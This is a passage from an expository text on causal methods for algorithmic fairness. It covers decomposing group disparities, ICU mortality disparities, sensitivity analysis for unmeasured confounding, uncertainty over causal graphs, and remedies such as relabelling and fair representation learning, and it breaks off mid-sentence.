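*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities. These opportunities improve test scores both by preparing students better for college and by giving them access to test coaching. The college might consider race's influence on scores acceptable when it comes through preparation but not when it comes through coaching.

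Suppose opportunities are 4 for a typical student in group A and 0 for one in group B. Preparation is 50 plus twice the opportunities, and the test score is preparation plus opportunities. The student in group A then has a preparation of 58 and a score of 62, while the student in group B has 50 for both. To find the effect of coaching, which raises the score without changing preparation, we change group B's opportunities to 4 but keep preparation at 50. The score rises to 54, so coaching accounts for 4 points of the 12-point gap and preparation for the other 8.

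Path-specific fairness requires that the average decision for people with the same chosen features would not change if their group were changed only along the unacceptable causal paths. It is the same as counterfactual fairness when every path from group to the decision is unacceptable and the comparison uses all the recorded features.

### Dividing a gap into three parts

Plečko and Bareinboim divide an observed gap in an outcome (Y) between groups (G) into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part comes from the arrow G → Y. The indirect part comes from G → M → Y, where M stands for mediators, the variables that group may affect. The spurious part comes from confounders (Z), which are associated with group but are not effects of it. This part of the gap is real, but it is not an effect of group.

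Suppose an employer gives job applicants a score out of 100:

score = 20 + 3G + 2.5 × years of education + 0.2 × age

G is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Belonging to group A raises a person's education by 2 years, so the averages are 14 years in group A and 12 in group B. Applicants in group A also happen to be older, with an average age of 40 compared with 30. We can start with group B's average score and change one thing at a time:

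| Group on the direct path | Education | Age | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 30 | 56 | |
| A | 12 | 30 | 59 | 3 (direct) |
| A | 14 | 30 | 64 | 5 (indirect) |
| A | 14 | 40 | 66 | 2 (spurious) |

The three parts add up to the 10-point gap. Real relationships may not be linear, so the general method uses a weighted average. Let V(a, b, c) be the average outcome with group a on the direct path, the mediators that people would have in group b, and the confounders of group c. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, gives a formula for estimating it:

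V(a, b, c) = Σ E[Y | G = a, Z = z, M = m] × P(M = m | G = b, Z = z) × P(Z = z | G = c), summed over the values z and m

The parts are then:

- direct = V(A, B, B) − V(B, B, B)
- indirect = V(A, A, B) − V(A, B, B)
- spurious = V(A, A, A) − V(A, A, B)

Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious parts in the opposite direction and subtract them, which gives the same result. The middle terms cancel when the parts are combined, so the total equals the gap even if the causal graph is wrong. A matching total is therefore not evidence that the analyst has separated the parts correctly.

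The direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity require different assumptions to estimate. To estimate the spurious part, the analyst must measure enough confounders that group membership and the outcome share no unmeasured common cause. The rest of the disparity is then the total effect of group membership.

Splitting the total effect into direct and indirect parts also requires that group and the mediators have no hidden common cause, and that the mediators and the outcome have none either. Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis because department choice and admission might have such a cause. Unrecorded mediators are another problem, because effects that pass through them are counted as direct. If group affects hiring through professional contacts and the data do not cover contacts, the "direct" part will include that effect.

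The data must also satisfy positivity, meaning that they include people from both groups with similar confounders and mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that arrows within the set of mediators, or within the set of confounders, do not affect the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the disparity, so analysts do not need to know how the variables within each set affect each other.

The order of the changes can matter if the employer rewards education differently in each group. Suppose the employer gives 2.5 points per year of education in group A but only 1.5 in group B, and the direct advantage of belonging to group A is 3 points for someone with 12 years of education and 5 points for someone with 14. Changing group on the direct path first gives a direct part of 3 and an indirect part of 5. Changing education first gives a direct part of 5 and an indirect part of 3. Plečko and Bareinboim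 suggest averaging the two results, which gives 4 for each part.

As in the Berkeley data, biases in opposite directions can cancel out. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a comparable young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than a comparable older woman. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero.

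### Deaths in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to deaths after admission to intensive care. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The American data covered 38,844 patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 4,640 were African American. The paper treats age, sex and, in Australia only, socioeconomic status as confounders, and chronic health, the reason for admission and the severity of illness as mediators.

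The table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points. A positive number means minority patients were less likely to die.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total gap | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The total gaps in death rates have opposite signs in Australia and the US, but each part of the gap has the same sign in both countries. Minority patients were younger on average, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 years in the US, which lowered their death rate. Their worse chronic health and more frequent unplanned admissions raised it.

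The direct part was unexpected, because minority patients were more likely to survive than majority patients with the same recorded characteristics. The researchers doubted a biological explanation because the two minority populations have very different ancestry. They also thought unrecorded poverty was unlikely to explain the difference, since poverty normally makes survival worse.

They suggest that the cause is a difference in who reaches intensive care. Suppose 10 people in every 10,000 in each group become critically ill, and 20% of them die. In group B, another 10 in every 10,000 enter intensive care with milder illness that better primary care would have prevented, and 5% of them die. The death rate in intensive care is then 20% for group A and 12.5% for group B, even though group B has more deaths per 10,000 people (2.5 compared with 2). If the recorded measures of severity do not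 fully distinguish the milder cases, part of group B's lower death rate in intensive care will look like a direct benefit of belonging to that group.

Other evidence supports this explanation. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. The protective effect appeared among medical admissions in both countries. Minority patients were also more likely to return to intensive care. A hospital might interpret the direct part as evidence that it was treating minority patients especially well, when the number could instead reflect poor care before they arrived.

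The division also depends on how the researchers classified socioeconomic status. They treated it as a confounder because it may be associated with ethnicity without being an effect of it. Someone who thinks discrimination has made Indigenous people poorer would call it a mediator. That reclassification would move some of the disparity between the spurious and indirect parts without changing the total gap of 0.4 points.

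Plečko has since extended the method to survival over time, so that researchers can calculate the three parts for each point after admission.

### When a mediator is a legitimate reason

In the hiring example, the analysis attributes 5 of the 10 points to education, but it cannot show whether those points are fair. If the job requires education, an employer might accept responsibility only for the 3 direct points. A critic might also count the 5 education points as unfair, for a total of 8, if group B has less education because the government gave its schools less money. Both could be right about the facts, since education can be relevant to a job and also a result of past injustice. They disagree about whether the employer should have to make up for the unequal school funding.

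Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two default positions. The sceptical position objects to every path from group membership to the decision unless it passes through a variable accepted as a legitimate reason. The "benevolent" position allows every path unless it passes through a variable identified as an unacceptable stand-in for group membership, such as a name. The choice of default matters most for variables that nobody has considered carefully.

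*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives examples of both kinds of mediator through which an applicant's political beliefs might affect hiring. An employer could justify a disparity that comes from applicants' records of community service, but not one that comes from their home addresses. If a path has several mediators, one legitimate mediator is enough to justify the whole path.

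That rule is too permissive when an injustice comes earlier on the path. In the path group → segregated neighbourhood → underfunded school → job skills → hiring, job skills are a legitimate reason for hiring someone, so the rule would allow the whole path, including the effects of segregation. The rule may be a reasonable limit on what one employer owes applicants, but it does not make the resulting disparity fair.

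Deciding whether direct and spurious effects are discriminatory also requires judgement. Binkyte and colleagues say direct effects always are and spurious effects never are. But Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a college may want to consider race directly as part of an affirmative action policy. And if the employer in the example has no good reason to favour older applicants, group B could reasonably object to losing 2 points because its members are younger.

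A disparity can be too large even when it arises through a legitimate mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that a permitted indirect effect on the prediction should equal the indirect effect on the true outcome. Suppose each year of education improves job performance by 1.5 points, but the employer awards 2.5 points for it. If the groups differ by 2 years of education, the indirect effect on the prediction is 5 points, of which only 3 are justified. If the employer used past salaries as the outcome instead of performance, and had always paid too much for education, the excess would wrongly count as justified.

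*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that a causal model makes the assumptions behind ideas of fairness explicit. This helps two people who disagree about a 10-point gap find out whether they disagree about the effect of education or about who is responsible for it.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

All these methods estimate what would happen if someone's group were different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu doubt that race or sex can be separated from the rest of a person's life in this way. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that sex exists first and then influences what people study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social expectations, including those about what women study, are part of what makes sex a social category. If they are right, the arrow represents part of the category as one of its effects. There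 is then no clear answer to how a university would treat a woman "if she were a man and everything else were the same", because some of "everything else" is part of being a woman in that society.

A related objection comes from a slogan in statistics, "no causation without manipulation". Researchers cannot assign race at random as they can a drug. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the effect of race has a precise meaning in a specified causal model, even if nobody could change a person's race. This answers the worry that the formulas are meaningless, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the model may misdescribe what race and sex are.

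*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and decide what makes one close to the actual world. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) illustrates how much the choice can matter. It tested four predictors of law students' grades, including one built to satisfy the usual version of counterfactual fairness. Under a different kind of counterfactual, all four failed one version of the paper's fairness test.

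Some researchers avoid the problem by studying perceived race. They can randomly change the name on a job application, or hide a person's appearance from a decision-maker. This makes the question clear, because it is about how an employer responds to information that can actually be changed. But the question is also narrower, because such an experiment does not measure how race affected the applicant's schooling. A name may also suggest social class.

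Others study a particular component or marker of group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. Kilbertus and colleagues define a predictor R as free of discrimination based on a marker P if, for all values p and p′:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Suppose an applicant has 2 fewer months of work experience because of how employers reacted to their unfamiliar name, and a hiring model awards 3 points per month of experience. Deleting the name from the model still leaves the applicant 6 points lower. To remove the name's overall influence, the model has to add 6 points for applicants with such names. Deleting the name is enough only if the name does not affect any of the other features.

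Part of the objection still holds under this reply. An effect of names or language is easier to define and test than an effect of race, but such effects will not necessarily add up to the effect of race as a whole. This may not matter to an auditor examining one employer's decisions, but it matters much more for claims about how much of a lifelong disparity is "due to race".

### Causal criteria that lead to worse decisions

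Even if everyone accepts the causal graph, enforcing a causal criterion can have bad results. In an invented example, a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. If admitted, 80% of applicants with high test scores would graduate, compared with 30% of those with low scores. Group A has 60 high scorers and group B has 40.

| Policy | Admitted from group B | Expected graduates |
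|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone with a 50% chance | 50 | 55 |
| Admit 49 high scorers from group A, and 40 high and 11 low scorers from group B | 51 | 74.5 |

The lottery produces fewer graduates and less diversity. Anyone who wants more graduates and does not object to admitting more students from group B should prefer the other policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness can require a college to use such a lottery. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the best policies under this criterion and under path-specific fairness both gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

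To prove this, suppose the college sees only race and test score, and consider the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission. Under the criterion, this chance must equal the average chance the applicant would have had as a member of another group. If the applicant could have had any test score in that group, the average covers every score there. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so everyone in the other group must have this same chance. Repeating the argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

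The result for counterfactual equalized odds has a different explanation. This criterion requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The best policies set one cutoff for each group, so with two groups the college chooses two cutoffs. Those two cutoffs must meet three conditions, one from filling the available places and two from the criterion, and they can meet all three only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not specific to causal definitions.

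The general theorem states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of these criteria, there is another policy that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer. Decision-makers in this class agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but they can value diversity differently. The theorem also assumes that applicants' estimated value to the college varies smoothly, without large clusters of applicants sharing the same value.

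"Worse for everyone" therefore refers to decision-makers with these preferences, not to every applicant, because some low scorers in group A would get in under the lottery but not under the alternative. The theorem also does not show how large the loss is. The loss was large for the lottery in the simulation, but a policy could be only slightly worse by every decision-maker's standards.

Counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that rejected applicants in each group would have been equally likely to graduate, is an exception because it can be compatible with a good policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that it still fails in some common situations where the group the college wants to help has a lower average graduation rate. The lottery result also does not apply if changing someone's group would shift their score by a fixed amount. In the insurance example, group always added 2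 to a driver's taste for red, so the insurer could subtract it and still make useful predictions, but real effects probably vary between people.

Adding a variable that race does not affect would not necessarily help. If the college also knew applicants' ages, it could select by age under the criterion, but not by test score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences. For example, a college would decide how much it values graduation and diversity, estimate how admission affects each applicant, and choose the policy with the best expected result. This still requires causal reasoning, but about the effects of decisions rather than the effects of race. It also requires people to agree on what they value. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) also examines whether the objective itself is fair, since a policy can be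 unfair because of the goal it optimises.

Someone who thinks that people have a right not to be disadvantaged by their race could reject this approach. For them, fairness limits how a college may pursue its goals, even when breaking that limit would produce a better total. The theorem does not refute this view, because it does not cover decision-makers who value fair procedures for their own sake. But it weakens the common argument that these criteria help disadvantaged groups. In the example above, the lottery admits fewer members of group B.

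### Causal evidence in court

Plečko and Bareinboim connect their three parts to US discrimination law. Disparate treatment corresponds to the direct part. Disparate impact can also include the indirect and spurious parts, except where the employer shows that business necessity justifies them. In the hiring example, someone claiming disparate treatment would cite the 3 direct points. In a disparate impact case, the employer would try to justify the 5 points from education. This mapping is Plečko and Bareinboim's interpretation of the law, and judges do not apply it as a formula.

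Disparate treatment and disparate impact cases also concern different causes. In the first, the question is whether a person's race or sex affected the decision, and in the second, whether the defendant's policy produced the disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity is not enough for a disparate impact claim without evidence that the defendant's policy caused it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has less force in disparate impact cases, because a court can imagine changing a policy.

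Automated systems make causal evidence harder to obtain, because the person bringing the case often cannot see how the system works. Binkyte and colleagues say that courts tend to rely on experts' opinions about whether a system generally performs well. Such opinions are weak evidence about discrimination, because an accurate system can still use group membership. They suggest that experts instead use software to propose a causal graph from the data, correct it with knowledge of the field, and classify each mediator as a legitimate reason or a proxy for group membership. Opposing experts could still draw different graphs.

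Courts often have to decide what happened to one person using statistical evidence about many. Suppose an experiment sends an employer applications that are identical except for the names, which are chosen at random. The employer calls back 10% of applicants with names typical of group A and 6% of those with names typical of group B. For at least 4% of applications, a group A name would have led to a call and a group B name would not. The share could be as high as 10%, if none of the applications called back with a group A name would have been called back with a group B name.

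Since the employer rejected 94% of applications with group B names, between 4.3% and 10.6% of those rejected would have received a call with a group A name. Plečko and Bareinboim call this share the probability of sufficiency, and data alone generally cannot determine it exactly. The experiment is strong evidence that the employer discriminates, but it cannot show that any particular applicant would have received a call with a group A name.

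## Unmeasured confounders and uncertain causal graphs

A bank's files may omit whether an applicant has savings, and a court's may omit whether a defendant has a stable home. Methods that split a disparity into causal parts usually assume that such omissions do not bias the results. The recorded data cannot confirm this assumption, but a sensitivity analysis can show how large the effect of an omitted factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

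### How much one missing factor can explain

The simplest version uses the omitted-variable formula:

bias = effect of the missing factor on the outcome × difference in its frequency between groups

Suppose a bank approves 62% of applicants in group A and 56% in group B. Loan officers could see which applicants had savings but did not record it. Savings raise the approval rate from 50% to 70% in both groups, and 60% of group A has savings, compared with 30% of group B. Multiplying the 20-point effect of savings by the 30-point difference in how common they are gives 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points, the whole gap. If the gap were 10 points, 4 would remain unexplained.

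A factor with an effect of 10 points and a frequency difference of 60 points between the groups would also explain the 6-point gap. Neither number can be below 6, because the other cannot be above 100, so a weak factor cannot explain a large gap. A missing factor can also hide discrimination. If savings were 30 points more common in group B, the difference in how the bank treats similar applicants would be 12 points, not 6.

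If the auditor has already adjusted for income, the relevant frequencies are those among people with the same income, so a factor that is strongly correlated with income adds little. The formula also assumes the factor has the same effect in both groups. If group membership is one reason group B has lower savings, savings are a mediator, and the 6 points may still be unfair.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball et al., 2019) traces this reasoning back to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. If smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers only because of some hidden trait, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The calculation cannot show whether such a trait exists, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether it is plausible.

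### Calculating a range

Other methods calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that a quantity could have. Each needs different data and requires the auditor to limit a different kind of error.

| Question | Data and assumptions | What the auditor limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could bad data change a fairness measure? | Group, recorded outcome and prediction | Share of wrong labels or missing people, or the effect of another policy | Range for the measure |
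| Do people in equal need get equal treatment? | Features, outcomes from before the treatment existed, and later treatment decisions | How closely treatment follows unrecorded signs of need (optional) | Range for each group's treatment rate |
| Is a model still counterfactually fair? | Features and a causal graph | Correlation between the unexplained parts of the features | Largest average change in predictions |
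| How large are the direct, indirect and spurious effects? | Confounders, mediators and a causal graph | Strength of hidden confounding | Range for each effect |

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first question with software that finds the smallest and largest values a fairness measure can take across all causal models that fit the data, the auditor's causal graph and the chosen limit. The software covers wrong labels, people missing from the data, and other policies that affect outcomes, such as an interest rate that makes a loan harder to repay. In a review of 14 standard fairness datasets, all had at least one of these problems and about 60% had all three.

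The researchers then trained three types of model on these datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, which makes sense because wrong labels cannot affect a measure that ignores outcomes. Error rates were more fragile. Predictive parity, which compares how often predictions are right in each group, was the most fragile. One test used Adult, a standard set of US census records on who earns more than $50,000. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, a model trained to satisfy equalized odds could have had the largest possible violation.

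Such small problems can have large effects because they could all fall on one small group. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 patients, 1,000 belong to group B. Of these, 500 are recorded as ill, and a model flags 300 of the 500, a true positive rate of 60%. If the 200 it missed were in fact healthy, the actual rate would be 100%. If the 300 it flagged were the healthy ones, the rate would be 0%. In either case, no more than 3% of all patients would be mislabeled.

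Real errors are unlikely to be this concentrated, and an assumption about how they arise can narrow the range a lot. Take a COMPAS-like score, and suppose that every recorded reoffence is real but police miss some. Fawkes and colleagues show that if, within a group, a reoffender's chance of being caught does not depend on the score, the recorded false negative rate is correct however many offences police miss. For example, if 1,000 people reoffend, 700 of them with high scores, and police catch a random half, then 350 of the 500 caught have high scores. The false negative rate is 30% whether it is calculated from all reoffenders or only from those caught.

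The false positive rate is still wrong. If another 1,000 people do not reoffend and 200 of them have high scores, the true rate is 20%. But the 500 people who reoffended without being caught, 350 of whom have high scores, are also recorded as not reoffending, so the measured rate is (200 + 350) / 1,500, or about 37%. The assumption that makes the false negative rate correct is also doubtful, because COMPAS uses past arrests, so people whom police watch closely may have both higher scores and a higher chance of being caught. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create false confidence, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

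### Who gets a scarce treatment

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, ask whether patients who would die without a treatment are equally likely to receive it in every group. They use records from before the treatment existed, which show how risky the illness was for people with given features.

Sometimes the data can reveal a disparity without any assumption that limits hidden factors. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 did not need treatment, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients in need received it, or 44% to 56%. If doctors treat only 30 of 100 equally ill patients in another group, between 22% and 33% of those in need received treatment. The ranges do not overlap, so patients in need are treated less often in the second group, whatever the doctors knew.

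The researchers applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using a US database of more than 7 million people with confirmed infections. Without a limit on hidden factors, the results were uninformative because few patients would have died. For example, if 1 patient in 100 would die and doctors treat 20, that patient may or may not be among the 20, so the share of patients who would die that doctors treat could range from 0% to 100%.

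They therefore added a limit, γ. Among patients with the same recorded features, compare the treatment rate of those who would survive without treatment with the rate of those who would die. The ratio of the two must lie between 1/γ and γ, so a γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If t is the overall treatment rate for these patients and p is their risk of death without treatment, the rate among those who would die is between:

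t / (p + γ(1 − p)) and t / (p + (1 − p)/γ)

When p is close to zero, the range is roughly t/γ to t × γ. If treatment rates are 25% in one group and 20% in another, a γ of 1.1 gives ranges of 22.7% to 27.5% and 18.2% to 22%, so a disparity remains. With a γ of 1.2, the ranges overlap.

In the real data, among patients who would die without treatment, Black patients were less likely to receive Paxlovid than white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. Byun and colleagues measured how much diabetes, a known risk factor, affected treatment and got a value of 1.09. A hidden factor would have to affect treatment more than diabetes does to explain away either disparity.

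This is useful evidence, but 1.11 is only slightly above 1.09, and several weaker hidden factors could add up. The method also assumes that the risk without treatment stayed the same for people with the same features. That is questionable because Paxlovid became available in December 2021, while the Omicron variant was spreading.

### Hidden confounding in causal definitions of fairness

Kilbertus and colleagues test models that satisfy counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if they belonged to another group. In one example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. To make it fair, the researchers remove the estimated effect of race from both features and use what is left. They assume that the leftover parts are unrelated, but something unrecorded, such as private tutoring, could raise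 both.

The method allows a correlation between the leftover parts, up to a chosen limit, and refits the causal model. It then calculates how much the supposedly fair predictions would change if each student's race were different. As the correlation increased, unfairness rose quickly at first, stayed fairly flat between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. A second test, which used survey answers to predict the health of UK National Health Service staff, showed a similar pattern.

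At every level of confounding, the fair model had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that causal methods help even when the graph is somewhat wrong. But they scored the ordinary models on a different measure, how far those models' predictions were from the fair model's, so the comparison does not show how much the ordinary models' predictions would change with race.

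In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculate separate ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They allow hidden factors to link group membership to the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They also train a model to keep the worst value in each range close to zero.

In one simulation, the direct effect was 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.05 to 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the new model. The second model's result varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so the size of the new model's improvement over it is uncertain.

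Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders, using data from a US survey of prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the new model predicted similar sentences for both. The training method can therefore change predictions on real data, but this does not show that the new predictions are fair, because nobody knows the true causal effects in these data.

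### Three graphs from the same data

Limits on hidden factors do not help if the arrows between the recorded variables are wrong. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs. Causal discovery algorithms use patterns in the data to narrow these down, but some graphs produce the same patterns. In each of A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, A and C are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same value of B. Only the collider A → B ← C produces a different pattern.

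In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three discovery procedures on the Adult data. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes those that the data do not support. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. FCI resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes, so it often leaves the direction of an arrow undetermined.

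PC found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a direct path from sex but no path from race. FCI found only one fully directed path from a protected attribute, from marital status to income, and left the roles of race, sex and age unresolved. No path appeared in all three graphs.

GES found no path from race to income among the recorded variables. An auditor who used only GES might report that race does not affect income, but the result does not support that broader claim. The data do not cover inherited wealth or unequal access to education, for example.

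The three graphs are not equally believable. PC and GES assume that there are no hidden common causes, which is hard to accept for income, so FCI's more cautious graph is probably more appropriate. Background knowledge can also settle the direction of some arrows, since a person's job cannot change their age. Zanna and colleagues present the example as an illustration and do not claim that any of the graphs is correct.

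### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues worry that such qualifications disappear when analysts pass their findings to managers or regulators. They propose a "Causal Card", a short document that accompanies a claim about fairness. It has six parts, shown here with a condensed version of their entries for the Adult data:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Whether race, sex, age and marital status have identifiable causal paths to high income. This is an illustration, not an audit of a real system. |
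| Causal graphs | Graphs from PC, GES and FCI, using the same variables |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count. The data do not directly cover discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education and jobs. |
| Stability | Sex has a path to income under PC and GES, but FCI leaves it unresolved. |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Response | Do not use one procedure alone to claim that a discriminatory path exists or does not exist. |

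The status applies to a particular claim rather than the whole graph, because the same graph can give good evidence about sex and poor evidence about race. A claim can also be "stable" if it holds under all plausible alternatives.

The card makes it easier for a critic to find the assumption they disagree with. But the categories have no numerical thresholds, and Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for which graphs are plausible enough to include. An organisation could therefore call a claim stable by leaving out inconvenient graphs. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards change what auditors or managers decide.

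### Fairness audits with many possible graphs

An auditor can also repeat the analysis with many graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) draw repeated samples from the data, run a causal discovery algorithm on each and collect all the resulting graphs. For each graph, they calculate how many people's predictions would switch if they belonged to a different group.

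In a simulation with one of the models, an average of about 20% of people with a negative prediction would have received a positive one, but estimates from different graphs ranged from 0% to 60%. Ruling out graphs in which other features affect group membership raised the average to 58% and narrowed the range to 50% to 67%. Instead ruling out an effect of group on one of the two features lowered the average to 0.4%, with a range of 0% to 7%. A narrow range can therefore come from an assumption about the graph, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

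The Adult results also depended on background knowledge. Without it, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. After Valério and colleagues specified that age, race, sex and native country come before variables such as education and occupation, the audit found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women. That specification is reasonable, but they used only ten repeated samples for Adult. They also assumed no hidden variables, so their ranges do not account for unmeasured confounders, the main problem with these data.

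Testing every possible graph can take too long. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sorting variables into those that group membership definitely affects, definitely does not affect, or might affect. Only the uncertain variables create multiple cases, so five of them give at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations to check. The method needs only the part of the graph around the protected attribute.

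One approach is to train a model with a penalty for the worst case. An older approach is to use only variables that group membership definitely does not affect, which is safer but discards useful information. But Su and colleagues note that even one reversed arrow in the causal graph can put a variable in the wrong category.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) uses heart failure data to compare graphs from several algorithms with one drawn by experts. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses arrows between clusters of variables, which are easier to estimate than arrows between single variables. For instance, an auditor might know that education affects employment without knowing how each school subject affects each feature of a job.

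### When the range is too wide

How narrow a range needs to be depends on the decision. If the direct effect of group membership on loan approval is between 2 and 15 percentage points, its size is very uncertain, but the bank is treating one group worse. If the range is from −5 to 10 points, the auditor cannot tell which group the bank favours. Reporting the midpoint of 2.5 points, or that the audit "found no discrimination", would hide this uncertainty. A hospital or court may still have to act, and Zanna and colleagues argue that uncertainty can be a reason for extra precaution when the possible harm is serious.

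Measuring a missing variable in a small sample can narrow the range of its possible contribution to a gap. In the savings example, suppose group A's approval rate is 10 points higher than group B's, and the auditor knows that savings raise approval by 20 points but not how many applicants in each group have them. Savings could account for anything from −20 to 20 points. The auditor surveys 400 random applicants from each group and finds savings among 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 23.4 to 36.6 points, so savings explain 4.7 to 7.3 points of the gap and leave 2.7 to 5.3 points unexplained. Another unrecorded factor could explain the rest.

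Experiments can determine which way an arrow in a causal graph points. A researcher can distinguish between A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C by changing B at random. If only C changes, the first graph is right; if only A changes, the second is; if both change, the third is. For example, a college could offer free test coaching to randomly chosen applicants to find out how much coaching raises scores. Random choice makes hidden factors equally common, on average, among applicants who receive the offer and those who do not. The experiment would not show why some groups normally get less coaching.

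When an experiment would be unethical or too expensive, a natural experiment may help. Byun and colleagues used records from before and after Paxlovid became available. They suggest using the same approach when a policy starts in one place before another. If one county introduces housing assistance and its neighbour does not, the neighbour's records can show how many people become homeless without help. The comparison works only if people with the same recorded features face the same risk in both counties, which might not be true if rents are rising faster in one.

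## What corrections achieve and what they leave undecided

An auditor who has found the likely cause of a disparity can look for a remedy that fits it. The table lists four data problems and what happened when companies or researchers tried to fix them.

| Problem | Remedy | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few faces of Black women | Collect more | Microsoft quickly improved its results for Black women | Experiments with balanced face data have still found gaps |
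| Few X-rays of one sex | Rebalance the training data | Models performed better on that sex | Differences between hospitals' data |
| Medical cost used as a stand-in for illness | Change the label | Black patients' excess illness at equal scores fell by 84% | Recorded diagnoses may still miss some illness |
| No outcomes for detained defendants | Estimate them from lenient judges' cases | A racial gap in risk scores disappeared and the error fell by 12.1% | The outcome still included rearrests |

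These results come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. Changing the label takes little work if a better measure is already in the files, as it was at the hospital. Courts usually lack such a measure. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the common compromise of predicting only arrests for violent offences, because researchers believe these arrests reflect actual offending more accurately. The model then has fewer cases to learn from and does not cover other crimes.

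### Removing group information from a model

Some developers try to stop a model from using group membership. Deleting race or sex from the inputs does little if the remaining inputs reveal it, as chest X-rays do. Fair representation learning goes further by training the model so that its internal features do not reveal a person's group. One common method trains a second model to predict the group from those features and penalises the main model when the predictions are right.

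Whether this helps depends on why the groups differ. In an invented example, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. The training data have equal numbers of older and younger patients, and 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger patients have the disease. A patient with a shadow has a 63% chance of having the disease if older and 31% if younger. A model that cannot detect age will estimate 50% for both.

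If the disease is more common among older people, removing age has made the model worse for everyone with a shadow. But suppose the true rate is 20% in both age groups, and the hospital collected too many ill older patients and too few ill younger ones. Then the true risk for anyone with a shadow is 50%, and removing age has corrected the model.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a general version of this. They divide the features of an image into those that the disease causes, X_D, and those that reveal the patient's group, X_G. Removing group information is "effective" if an ordinary model would have used it, and "harmless" if the new model loses nothing that helps to predict the label Y. These goals have conflicting requirements:

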